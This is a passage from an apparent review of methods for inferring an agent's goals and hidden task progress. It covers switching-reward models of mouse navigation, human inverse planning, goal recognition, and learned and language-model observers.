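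HIQL predicted new runs better than DIRL, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that an animal's intentions probably change in steps. However, some of HIQL's advantage may come from something other than switching, since it also beat DIRL in a simulated grid when each had only one reward function. HIQL also can't connect a switch with its cause, since it gives a thirsty mouse the same chance of becoming "tired" on the way to the port as just after a drink.

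In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) addressed this with SWIRL, a model in which the probability of the next mode, P(z′ | z, s), depends on the mouse's position s as well as its current mode z. Position roughly indicates when the mouse last drank. They reason that a mouse that has just drunk and is still near the port will probably look for something else to do, while a mouse far from the port has probably been away for a while and may be thirsty again.

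SWIRL's rewards can also depend on the last few positions, but the number of combinations the model has to handle grows quickly, from 127² = 16,129 with two positions to about 2 million with three. Two positions show which way the mouse is heading, but not whether it drank half a minute ago.

In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM), Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) use a recurrent neural network that learns which parts of the past matter, so researchers don't have to decide in advance how far back its memory should reach. The network carries a summary of everything so far from one step to the next and gives a probability for each mode. In 238 sequences of 500 steps from the thirsty mice, they found three modes, which they interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring.

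On sequences held back from training, PRISM had a log-likelihood of −0.65, and SWIRL with two positions had −0.73. If these are natural logarithms averaged over decisions, as their size suggests, PRISM assigned the mouse's actual choice a typical probability of 52 percent and SWIRL assigned it 48 percent. PRISM's log-likelihood kept rising as Sheng and colleagues added modes.

| Number of modes in PRISM | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual choice |
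|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% |

Sheng and colleagues chose three modes because the gains shrink beyond three, the task has two obvious events (reaching water and reaching home), and SWIRL's main results also use three. We can't tell from the scores alone how many goals a mouse has.

The comparison with SWIRL may also be uneven. At each step, PRISM's network receives the mouse's position and the action it takes there, and then weights each mode's contribution to explaining that same action. If the held-out scores use these weights, the network can improve the scores by favoring whichever mode fits the action it has just received. More modes would give it more to choose from, which could partly explain why the score keeps rising.

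Sheng and colleagues also tested PRISM on a simulated agent whose hidden memory they knew. The agent tries to cross a five-by-five grid and has a "frustration counter" that goes up by one whenever it hits a barrier. With the counter at c, the agent switches between heading for the far corner and heading back to the start with probability

min(0.15c, 0.9)

so the chance is 15 percent after one barrier, 30 percent after two and 90 percent from the sixth onward. The counter returns to zero after a switch. A memoryless chain of modes can't represent this rule.

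PRISM predicted the agent's moves best, with HIQL close behind. PRISM's estimate of the current mode changed sharply after repeated barriers, as the true mode did. Its inferred rewards were only slightly better than HIQL's. In the "give up" mode, the average error in value was 5.60 for PRISM and 6.12 for HIQL. In the "reach the corner" mode, it was 2.40 for PRISM and 2.51 for HIQL, but a model with a single reward function did better than both, at 2.06.

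PRISM can therefore detect a trigger that builds over time. But the simulated agent did switch between two policies, so the experiment couldn't show whether PRISM would mistake the stages of a single task for separate goals.

### When modes look like stages

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people steering a robot arm to handle objects, without labels for what the people were doing. With four modes, it separated the recordings into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. These modes look more like stages of one task than separate goals, because someone who wants to move an object approaches it to grasp it, and grasps it to carry it. Sheng and colleagues, however, take their experiments to suggest that both biological and artificial agents switch goals.

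A mode can also reflect a change in what an animal knows. In a second experiment that Zhu and colleagues analyzed, thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse was choosing well, the experimenters moved the water to the other spout. Using HIQL, Zhu and colleagues found an "exploitation" mode, in which mice chose correctly 86 percent of the time, a "disengaged" mode (64 percent) and an "exploration" mode (56 percent). The exploration mode appeared mainly just after the water moved and lasted only a few trials. A mouse whose only goal throughout was water could also start trying both spouts when its usual one ran dry.

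We can describe the thirsty mice in the labyrinth in the same way, with a single reward machine. In the node "water ready", the mouse earns a reward for drinking, and drinking moves the machine to the node "port empty". There the mouse earns a reward for reaching home, and after 90 seconds the machine returns to "water ready". An exact version would need about 90 extra nodes to count the seconds, at one step per second. Under this description, the mouse has one goal with a timer, and it heads home because it has finished the first stage.

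Shehab and colleagues applied their method for recovering reward machines to data from mice. The method assumes that one machine produced all the behavior, but a good fit wouldn't show that a mouse has only one goal, because the method separates nodes wherever behavior differs, whatever the reason. If a mouse really changed its goal after every drink, the recovered machine would have a node for each goal.

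The two descriptions can even have the same memory. If all of SWIRL's switching probabilities are 0 or 1, its rule for changing modes is a reward machine's rule for changing nodes, with positions as the events. The rewards don't distinguish the descriptions either, because for any choice probabilities there is a reward function that fits them, and an observer can find one for each mode. A switching model can therefore exactly copy an agent with one staged goal, as long as the model's modes change when the agent's nodes do.

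*Belief-Based Reinforcement Learning Explains the Dynamics of Memory-Dependent Navigation Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a one-goal model for mice searching for water at several ports. In the model, each mouse maximizes its reward and remembers imperfectly where it found water. In preliminary results, agents rewarded only for water didn't match the mice well, but agents that were also penalized for distance matched them much better. So some choices that seem to show a competing goal, such as passing up a distant port, may come from the effort of getting there. These results compare only one-goal agents, so they don't show whether a model with switching goals would fit better or worse.

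### When the animal loses its place

An animal's memory of its place in a task can also be wrong, and the mistakes can look like a change of goal. In *Learning to use past evidence in a sophisticated world model*, Ahilan, Solomon and colleagues (2019) studied six rats that held down a lever to earn rewarding brain stimulation. The trials repeated in a fixed cycle of three. The first, a "lead" trial, offered strong stimulation for one second of pressing. The second, a "test" trial, varied in the strength of the stimulation and the pressing time required. The third, a "trail" trial, offered stimulation too weak to be worth the effort. Every trial began with the same strong burst, so the rats had to remember the cycle to know which kind of trial was starting.

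Ahilan and colleagues looked at whether and how soon a rat first pressed the lever, before it could learn anything from the trial. Trained rats almost always pressed promptly on lead and test trials, and they ignored many of the worthless trail trials. But sometimes they pressed promptly on trail trials too, as if they suddenly wanted weak stimulation.

The preceding test trial explains most of these presses. If it resembled a lead trial, the rats tended to respond to the next trial as if it were a test trial, and if it resembled a trail trial, they tended to respond as if a new lead trial had begun. The rats seem to have known the order of the cycle but lost their place in it. *Forgetful Inference in a Sophisticated World Model*, a shorter account of the experiment, reports that one rat pressed on 94 percent of worthless trials after a test trial that resembled a lead trial, and on 45 percent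 after a test trial that resembled neither a lead nor a trail trial.

Ahilan and colleagues measured how well the rats kept track of their place in the cycle by fitting a model with a parameter γ (unrelated to the discount factor). At γ = 0, a rat relies fully on its memory of where it was in the cycle. At γ = 1, it relies only on the stimulation it has just received. For all six rats, a value in between fitted much better than either extreme.

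Each rat went through about 1,500 cycles. From the first third of the data to the last, four of the six rats became less likely to press promptly on worthless trials, and γ fell in the same four. The other two showed no significant change. Ahilan and colleagues conclude that most of the rats learned to track their progress more accurately. An observer who ignored memory might have concluded that these rats gradually came to value weak stimulation less.

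The cycle advanced regardless of what the rats did, so their memory was closer to a belief about the experiment than to a record of steps they had completed. Ahilan and colleagues also say it is hard to tell from behavior alone whether a rat updates a belief about the current trial or stores details of earlier ones. The same kind of mistake could occur in the labyrinth. A mouse that returns to the port 40 seconds after drinking may have misjudged the time, but a switching model can only represent the trip as a return of thirst.

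### A test based on planning ahead

The two explanations do differ in how the agent plans. In PRISM, the value of action a at position s in mode k is

Q_k(s, a) = r_k(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q_k(s′, a′)

where r_k is the reward function for mode k, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to position s′, and γ is again the discount factor. The same k appears on both sides, so the agent chooses as if the current mode would last forever, even though the network expects it to change. HIQL uses the same equation. DIRL and SWIRL use a smoother version of the maximum, but they also plan as if the current reward function were permanent.

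For an agent with one staged goal, the value is

Q(s, u, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(u, L(s′)) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, u′, a′)]

where R is the machine's reward and u′ = δ(u, L(s′)) is the node that follows u. Because u′ can differ from u, the value of finishing one stage includes what the agent can earn in the next.

Suppose an agent has to collect an item from either of two sites, A1 or A2, and bring it to B. A1 is 3 steps from the agent and 9 steps from B. A2 is 5 steps from the agent and 2 steps from B. A switcher that currently wants only to reach a collection site goes to A1, because it is closer. A planner that earns its reward at B goes to A2, because the whole trip takes 7 steps instead of 12.

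With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, the switcher values A1 at 0.9² = 0.81 and A2 at 0.9⁴ = 0.66. The planner values them at 0.9¹¹ = 0.31 and 0.9⁶ = 0.53. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 20 and we treat the choice of site as a single decision, the switcher goes to A1 96 percent of the time, and the planner goes to A2 99 percent of the time. One trip to A2 would then favor the planner by a likelihood ratio of about 22 to 1.

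That calculation assumes that the switcher likes both sites equally. If it doesn't, an observer could explain every trip to A2 by assuming that A2 has a higher reward. A better test is to move only B and leave the start and both collection sites in place, making sure that the agent knows where B is.

| Position of B | Total steps via A1 | Total steps via A2 | Switcher that likes both sites equally | Planner |
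|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 steps from A1, 2 from A2 | 12 | 7 | A1 | A2 |
| 2 steps from A1, 9 from A2 | 5 | 14 | A1 | A1 |

The switcher doesn't consider B's position until it has reached a collection site, so if it prefers A2 for some other reason, it should still prefer A2 after B moves. The planner should change its first choice as soon as it learns where B is. This comparison also helps avoid mistaking a habit of movement for planning. Rosenberg and colleagues found that simple local turning rules, which require no memory of places visited, largely explain how mice search the labyrinth. A tendency to turn one way could take a mouse to A2, but it wouldn't change just because B had moved.

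The test is more informative if the agent's first choice changes with B. An agent that keeps going to A1 may be a switcher, but it may also have one staged goal and plan only as far as the next subgoal, or it may earn part of its reward for collecting the item. If the reward at B were less than about 71 percent of the reward for collecting, even a planner with a discount factor of 0.9 would choose A1 in both layouts.

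An agent that switches goals could also act like one that plans through the stages of a single goal, if it expected to want B later and already gave weight to that future reward. But its modes would then work exactly like the nodes of a reward machine, so calling them separate goals would not change any prediction. The test therefore measures whether rewards in later stages affect what the agent does now.

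None of the labyrinth studies ran this test or compared any of the four switching models with a model of one goal pursued in stages. The maze couldn't have supported the test anyway. It has one water port and one exit, and its passages branch without rejoining, so there is only one direct route between any two places. An agent that switches goals and an agent that plans one goal in stages would take the same routes to the water and home.

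The timing of a mouse's return to the port might still help show whether it planned ahead. A mouse that planned ahead and could judge 90 seconds would leave early enough to arrive when the water came back. If it moved one node per second, it would set off 84 seconds after its last drink from six nodes away, and after 78 seconds from twelve nodes away. A mouse whose thirst returned after a fixed time would set off at the same moment from either place. However, SWIRL and PRISM can learn to switch to the water mode earlier when the mouse is farther away, so either could reproduce the planner's timing without planning past the switch.

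## How do people and automated observers infer goals when earlier steps were not seen?

People readily explain behavior by steps they didn't see. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to one destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand we missed, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to the next one. Baker and colleagues modeled each explanation and compared the models with people's judgments, but they always showed people the whole path, as most later researchers have. We therefore mostly have to predict the effect of a missing beginning from what each model assumes about the first step it receives.

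### Inverse planning

Baker and colleagues propose that people understand actions by inverse planning. The observer has a rough idea of how someone with a given goal would plan, and looks for the goals that make the observed actions likely. The calculation is the same as in Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann-rational agent. The model penalizes every step until the agent reaches its goal, so direct routes are the most probable.

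The models differ in what a goal can be. In the fixed-goal model, the agent heads for one place until it arrives, so any detour must be noise. In the changing-goal model, the agent may switch to a new goal after any action, with a fixed probability. In the subgoal model, the agent may make one stop on the way to its final goal. Baker and colleagues also tested the rule of thumb that the agent probably wants whatever it last moved toward. This is the changing-goal model with the goal free to change after every action.

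Only the subgoal model needs progress memory, because in that model the agent's next move depends on whether it has already made its stop. An observer who sees the whole path can tell, for each possible stop, whether the agent has passed through it.

### What people inferred in the mazes

In the first experiment, 16 people watched small circles, described as aliens, move across a grid toward one of three marked goals. The animation paused before the alien arrived, and people rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths to a single visible goal. They then judged whether the same alien, starting somewhere new, would go directly to the goal or pass through a particular midpoint. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and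 people's average judgments.

| What people judged | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| The goal at an earlier moment | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| The route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb also describes someone who sees only the last step. Its correlation of 0.96 in the first experiment means that the earlier steps added little in most of these animations. They mattered in mazes where a wall had a gap. In some of these, the alien went around the wall, and its latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. Someone who missed the start would have had no reason to prefer A.

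The second experiment put the subgoal model at a disadvantage, so its results are weaker evidence against subgoals than they seem. The model output only the alien's final goal, so its answer was the same for every moment of a path. The animations also never showed an alien completing an errand at a marked goal. When an alien seemed to be heading for A and then turned to B, it had not yet reached A, so a change of mind was the natural explanation.

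People did infer stages when the evidence favored them. In the third experiment, they expected the indirect route more strongly when the detour was larger and when paths from different starting points passed through the same midpoint. The changing-goal model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so it couldn't predict that the detour would happen again. This is evidence against models in which goals change at random moments, but a model like SWIRL, in which the chance of a switch depends on position, could learn to switch at the midpoint.

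Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen so far. When the researchers scored each model on all the paths in an experiment, the highest-scoring model also best matched people's judgments. The changing-goal model scored 9.7 log-likelihood units higher than the subgoal model in the first experiment, but the subgoal model scored 57.8 units higher in the third.

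These results don't show how people handle a stage they missed, because the alien left a visible trace and, in the third experiment, the earlier paths stayed on the screen. If each of those paths had been shown only from the midpoint, it would have looked like a direct route to the goal. The fixed-goal model would have explained it perfectly, and people would have had no obvious reason to expect a detour from a new starting point.

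### Beliefs and combined desires

Later models also infer what the agent believes. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues asked people about a student looking for lunch on a campus where food trucks park in different places. Suppose the student can see a Korean truck, walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. An observer would naturally infer that the student's favorite is a third truck, which sells Mexican food, and that the student hoped to find it behind the building.

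An observer who sees only the walk back would conclude that Korean food is the favorite. This observer is missing information about the student's beliefs, which a model that tracks beliefs can recover from the full path. But the student might also have gone behind the building to return a library book. The walk back would look the same, and a model whose only hidden variables are beliefs and tastes would still explain it as a choice about food.

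*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio et al., 2017) instead widened the set of goals by letting simple desires combine through words such as "and", "or" and "then", so a model can represent "first A, then B" as a single desire. An agent with that desire has to keep track of whether it has been to A, which makes this one of the clearest representations of progress in work on how people understand each other.

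The starting point of a path is important for telling these desires apart. Suppose a bakery is 2 steps from where someone starts, a bank is 5 steps away, and the two are 4 steps apart. Going to the bakery first takes 6 steps and going to the bank first takes 9, so a person who wants both in any order ("and") goes to the bakery first, as does a person who must visit the bakery before the bank ("then"). If the start is instead 2 steps from the bank and 5 from the bakery, going to the bakery first takes 3 extra steps, so choosing that route is evidence for "then". An observer who sees only the walk from the bakery to the bank doesn't know where the trip began, and so can't tell "and" from "then", even if a paper bag shows that the person has been to the bakery.

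### Inferring a plan as it unfolds

People don't plan everything in advance, and an observer who assumes they do will misread their mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that plans a short way ahead, carries out that plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. Each round of planning has a random limit on how many possibilities the agent can consider. Their algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, treats the agent's current plan as a hidden variable. If the observer sees the states and actions clearly, the probability of goal g is

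P(g | s, a) ∝ P(g) · Σ_p Π_t P(pₜ | sₜ, pₜ₋₁, g) · P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ)

Here pₜ is the plan at time t. The first factor is the probability that the agent keeps or extends its previous plan in this way, and the second is the probability that it then takes the observed action. The sum over plans has the same form as the Bayesian sum over progress. The sum over plans has far too many terms to calculate, so the algorithm keeps a limited number of hypotheses, each a goal and a plan. It extends each plan only when new actions arrive, lowers the weight of hypotheses whose predictions are wrong, and can replace poor ones.

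In the main test by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a player in a maze wants one of three gems and may need single-use keys to open doors on the way. Eight people inferred the goal at several points along ten paths, six of which included mistakes or failures. The algorithm's probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgments, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. In one path, the player took a key, headed off, and then went back for a second key. People and the algorithm both inferred that the player wanted the blue gem. Bayesian IRL continued to favor the yellow gem, because under Boltzmann noise an agent is fairly likely to undo its own steps by accident.

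The plan is a kind of memory, since two players in the same position with the same goal may act differently if their plans differ. But the plan contains what the player intends to do next, and the goal is always a final state, such as having the blue gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the restriction to final states as a limitation, because real goals can also be steps toward other goals.

Every hypothesis begins with an empty plan in a known first state. This assumption does limited harm if the observer starts watching midway but can see which keys the player holds, because the keys are part of the state and a new plan from that state includes only the remaining steps. However, the algorithm lacks the rest of the plan the player was already following, so it may have difficulty explaining a few moves from a poor plan the player has not yet abandoned.

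The error is more serious when the keys are out of sight. A player who already has a hidden key walks straight to a locked door. An algorithm that models the player as starting without a key predicts that anyone who wants the gem behind that door will fetch a key first, so it lowers the probability of the correct gem.

One remedy is to give each hypothesis a randomly drawn amount of earlier progress, but the algorithm would then need enough hypotheses to include unlikely amounts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues got good results with ten per goal. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the robot courier collected the mail before the observer arrived. In about 90 percent of runs (0.99¹⁰), all ten hypotheses for "collect mail, then deliver coffee" would start without the mail. The algorithm would then make the same mistake as an observer who assumes no earlier progress. Giving each level of progress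 its own hypotheses, weighted by how likely that level is, would avoid this.

### Counting the necessary steps

In planning research, goal recognition means inferring which goal on a list an agent is pursuing. One approach uses landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that achieves a goal. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, calculate each goal's landmarks and rank the goals by how many of these the agent has achieved. In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. After the agent moves E from A to D, it has achieved 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, so RED ranks first.

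If an agent must pass through A, B and C in that order and the observer sees it at C, the method counts A and B as achieved even if the observer missed them. This rule represents unseen progress directly, without probabilities, but it can overestimate that progress.

Suppose a robot delivering coffee has three landmarks: having the coffee, reaching the office, and handing the coffee over. The task "collect mail, then deliver coffee" adds two more, reaching the mail room and having the mail. An observer who arrives late sees the robot reach the office with the coffee.

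| Goal | Landmarks the observer saw | With credit for earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Collect mail, then deliver coffee | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

The right-hand column is based on the assumption that the mail comes before the office in the list for the second goal. The credit then reverses the ranking, even if the robot had never been near the mail room. The rule establishes what must have happened if the robot has the second goal, but not how likely that is. In the Bayesian calculation, an observer who is certain that a robot with the second goal already has the mail would find the goals equally likely, whereas the credit counts steps that nobody saw as evidence for the longer task.

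Pereira and colleagues prove that the true goal always ranks first, possibly in a tie, but only if the observer sees every action without errors and no goal on the list contains another. Staged tasks often break the second condition. In their example, an agent passes through seven places, from a to g, and both d and g are listed as possible goals. When the agent reaches d, the halfway point, goal d is 100 percent complete and goal g is 57 percent complete, so the method ranks d first even though the true goal is g. When the agent reaches g, the two goals are tied.

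Their experiments include incomplete records, and they report accuracy similar to or better than that of earlier planning-based methods, with much shorter running times. But the observer always knows the initial state. Unlike a patrol, the block-stacking task also leaves physical evidence of progress, so the blocks can show the effects of an action missing from the record.

Ramírez and Geffner (2011), in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, considered agents that can't see everything around them. The observer knows the agent's model of the world but not its goal, and sees only some of its actions. For each possible goal, the method simulates many runs and checks what share of them fits the observed actions. The simulations fill in the missing actions and the agent's changing beliefs, so the method approximately sums over everything that may have happened before.

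The result depends on what counts as a fit. If the gaps can be any length, nearly every simulated run of "collect mail, then deliver coffee" contains three steps toward the office at some point. The steps then fit both goals equally well, and the method doesn't wrongly rule out the mail goal. But it also ignores when the observer looked. If the robot left its dock a minute ago and the mail room is five minutes away, those steps should count against the mail goal, which they can do only if the simulation includes time.

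### Observers that learn from examples

Researchers can train an observer on the behavior of many agents instead of giving it a planner. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet et al., 2018) introduced ToMnet, an early neural network of this kind. One part summarized an agent's behavior in past episodes, another its behavior so far in the current episode, and a third predicted what the agent would do next. The agents moved through small grid mazes and differed in which colored objects they preferred.

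Two of the tests involved memory. In one, some agents had a recurrent memory, some could see but not remember, and others were blind. ToMnet received no labels for these types but learned to predict their behavior differently. In the other, agents had to reach a star before going to their preferred object. While an agent was at the star, the researchers sometimes swapped the objects, either within its view or outside it. ToMnet learned to predict that agents that had not seen the swap would often go to the object's old location.

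The star is a subgoal, so these agents had to track whether they had reached it. But the network was shown them reaching it, and the researchers varied what the agents had seen of the swap. The test therefore isolates the effect of false beliefs, not hidden progress. A test of hidden progress would compare agents in the same place, some of which had reached the star and some of which had not, and would hide the earlier part of the episode from the network.

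ToMnet's design could have handled such a test with suitable training. A network trained on clips that start at random moments can learn how often agents have already finished a step. If half of the robots that want both the mail and the coffee delivery already have the mail when a clip begins, a well-trained network should give the same one-in-three probability as Bayes' rule in the earlier example. Training only on complete episodes would give the network no examples from which to learn this.

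*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) uses a simpler learned observer. It trains one policy for each possible goal from demonstrations, then chooses the goal whose policy best matches the observed actions. This helps with people who have consistent habits. If someone always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, setting off east suggests that they are going to work, even if the eastern route to the store is just as short.

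Each GRAIL policy depends only on the current state, so GRAIL has no progress memory and would model the two-room patrol as a series of coin tosses. But one of its tests seems to involve agents that need a small memory. Elhadad and colleagues added turns before each action without changing the agent's path. If the agent ends up facing its original direction, it must remember that it has already turned, or it would keep turning. With six possible destinations and 30 percent of the path visible, GRAIL's simplest version scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a method based on reinforcement learning scored 0.57. A memoryless observer can therefore recognize a destination even when the agent has some hidden memory, as long as each goal is a single place and the paths to those places differ.

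### Language models combined with inverse planning

Household tasks involve too many objects and rules for researchers to write a planner for each scene by hand, so several groups use language models. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 600 questions about people looking for objects in simulated apartments. Each question combines a video with a written description and asks which of two statements about the person's goal or beliefs is more likely. The paper's own method, BIP-ALM, converts the video and text into a list of facts and actions, then uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be under each combination of goal and belief. People answered 93 percent of the questions correctly, the better version of BIP-ALM answered 77 percent correctly, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered 44 percent correctly.

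Some questions depend on what happened much earlier in the clip. In one type, the person passes a container without opening it and doesn't return to it later, which suggests that they don't expect the object to be there. In another, the person opens a container and closes it without taking anything. Human participants concluded 83 percent of the time that the person wanted something else, but GPT-4V did so only 4 percent of the time. Jin and colleagues think GPT-4V assumed that the goal object had to be inside the container.

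These questions test memory of a search, which BIP-ALM represents as beliefs about where an object could be. In this model, the person initially considers every location equally likely and has one object as the goal. In one example, Emily passes a wine glass without taking it, so the correct answer is that she probably wants a cupcake. But suppose her task was to fetch a glass and then a cupcake, and she had put a glass on the dining table before the video began. She would also walk past the second glass, even though a glass was part of her goal, so the inference that the benchmark counts as correct is unreliable when earlier progress is hidden.

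*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a system in which a language model writes the rules of the world and lists what to infer about the agent. A planner based on sequential inverse plan search then does the inference. On the food-truck task, LIRAS's answers had correlations of 0.80 with people's judgments about beliefs and 0.75 with those about desires. The correlations for OpenAI's o3, which answered the questions directly, were 0.52 and 0.45.

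People also watched the same videos of the keys-and-gems game with different written rules. In one video, the player heads for a blue key on the right. If each key works only once, people think gem B is the most likely goal, because a player who wanted one of the others would have taken a closer key. If a key can open any number of doors of its color, both people and LIRAS rate gems A and B as about equally likely. The rule changes what the player has achieved by picking up a key, so an observer who has seen the complete video still needs to know the rule.

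LIRAS can represent an agent's beliefs, goals, rewards and costs, but it has no separate variable for progress. It can treat finished steps as facts about the world if they are visible. Its vision model processes the picture one grid square at a time, so a key the player picked up before the first frame would not appear in any square unless the picture showed the player holding it. Ying and colleagues did not test videos that begin partway through a task.

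### Goals and agents as programs

Programs can describe stages more directly. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to invent goals for a game in which players launch a ball at bins, conveyor belts and other objects. They collected 394 goals and translated them into programs that score each shot. The programs can require something to happen once, at the end, or in a certain order, using the word "then" for order. One player's goal was to get the ball over the conveyors without touching a portal and into a bin.

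The observer must infer a player's goal from the power and angle of several shots. The goals can have stages, but the player makes only one decision per shot. The ball then passes through the stages by itself, so the player never has to choose what to do next while remembering what has already happened. The representation could express progress, but this game can't test whether an observer infers an agent's memory of that progress.

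*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) represents the agent itself as a program. Its method, ROTE, prompts a language model with a record of an agent's actions to write short Python programs that would act the same way. A program can have internal states that it updates after each action and observation. These states work like the nodes of a reward machine, but without rewards. To score a program, ROTE assigns probability 1 − ε to the action the program predicts at each step, divides the remaining ε among the other actions, and multiplies the probabilities of the actions the agent took. It then predicts the next action using a weighted average over the best programs.

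In a grid world with colored blocks, ROTE predicted the next actions of scripted agents and people more accurately than the other automated methods, which included a recurrent network like ToMnet. Overall, it was about as accurate as people who made the same predictions, but people were better at predicting some behavior, such as patrolling the grid clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Neither task necessarily hides progress. In the patrol task, an agent's position on a clockwise route along the walls determines its next move. In the block task, the blocks already moved are visible in the corner.

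Explicit stages did not always help. When Jha and colleagues required the language model to write strict state machines, these worked as well as freer code for the scripted agents, but less well for people and significantly worse in a household simulator. The researchers suggest that people follow a general script but vary too much for a strict one. The study scored only predictions of actions, and a program can predict the next action well without identifying the goal.

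ROTE observed every agent from the first step. Starting late would do little harm on the two-room patrol. The language model could write a program that starts with the right room as the next stop, and the next few turns would show whether the program is in the correct phase. A late start is a bigger problem for the robot courier. Three steps toward the office fit two programs equally well: "go to the office" and a two-stage program that starts after the mail has been collected. ROTE favors short programs, so it would rank the first higher, and further steps toward the office would not change this.

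## Which observations and interventions separate the explanations?

A robot courier heading for the office takes the same steps whether it has already collected the mail or never needed to, so an observer can't learn which is true from more recordings of those steps. The observer needs a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions, and can sometimes create one by changing the robot's surroundings or its past.

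### Changing the surroundings

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) works out how much ambiguity about rewards an observer can remove by watching an agent in different environments. Some of the ambiguity comes only from how we write rewards down. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each changes no choice in any environment, and a constant reward is consistent with any behavior. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and no experiment removes it. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards would lead to different behavior in some environment, but not in the one the observer watched.

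In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may want only x, or it may also earn a smaller reward at a square y on the way. Moving the walls reveals that y is rewarding too. In a further maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 away, so the observer learns something about the relative size of the two rewards.

An experimenter who could decide what every action does could find the agent's rewards with few experiments. In each experiment, the agent chooses between many pairs of squares, which halves the list of candidates for the best square. The same procedure finds the worst one. For every other square, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability α and otherwise to the best. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives the square's reward, and each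 experiment halves the remaining uncertainty. With 100 squares and rewards between 0 and 1, about 21 experiments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01. The number of experiments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

Most experimenters can change only the layout of a maze, not the rewards in it. Amin and Singh simulated such experiments on a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 on the rest. Their algorithm picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible reward assignments as it can. After 25 mazes, the largest error in the estimated reward for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5.

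Reward machines have both representational ambiguity, such as what the nodes are named, and experimental ambiguity. In the two-room patrol, for example, we could find out whether waiting at the dock changes which room is due by observing the agent in a building where it can wait.

Amin and Singh's agents have no progress memory because each square has one fixed reward. The observer can use the walls to test that assumption. Suppose y is in a dead end. An agent that must visit y before x passes the same junction twice and turns a different way each time. A fixed reward for each square can explain this only if both directions are exactly equally good, and making the passage to x longer would break the tie. However, an agent that wanted y and then changed its goal to x would take the same route.

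Different agents can also supply the variation. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) considers recordings that show the world but not the actions. From one recording of a television, we can't tell whether a viewer changes the channels or the set does so by itself. If several viewers act differently enough, an observer who knows which viewer each recording comes from can recover the hidden actions and their effects, though not what the actions are called. It is unclear whether this would work for hidden stages, because two couriers with identical habits also act differently when they are at different stages of a task.

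### Experiments on black boxes

In automata theory, the hidden record is a machine's state. Edward Moore's 1956 paper on "gedanken-experiments" (thought experiments) set out the problem of an experimenter who chooses the inputs to a black box with a finite number of states and sees only its outputs. Lee and Yannakakis survey the methods that followed in *Conformance Testing*, and illustrate them with a machine that has three states and two inputs, a and b.

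| Current state | Input a | Input b | Outputs for a, then b |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Output 0, stay at s₁ | Output 1, go to s₂ | 01 |
| s₂ | Output 1, stay at s₂ | Output 1, go to s₃ | 11 |
| s₃ | Output 0, stay at s₃ | Output 0, go to s₁ | 00 |

If the experimenter doesn't know the current state, input a alone identifies s₂ but doesn't distinguish s₁ from s₃. Input a followed by b gives a different pair of outputs for each state, so it is a distinguishing sequence, which reveals the state the machine started in. A homing sequence only has to reveal the state the machine ends up in. These two inputs do both. For example, the outputs 01 show that the machine started in s₁ and is now in s₂.

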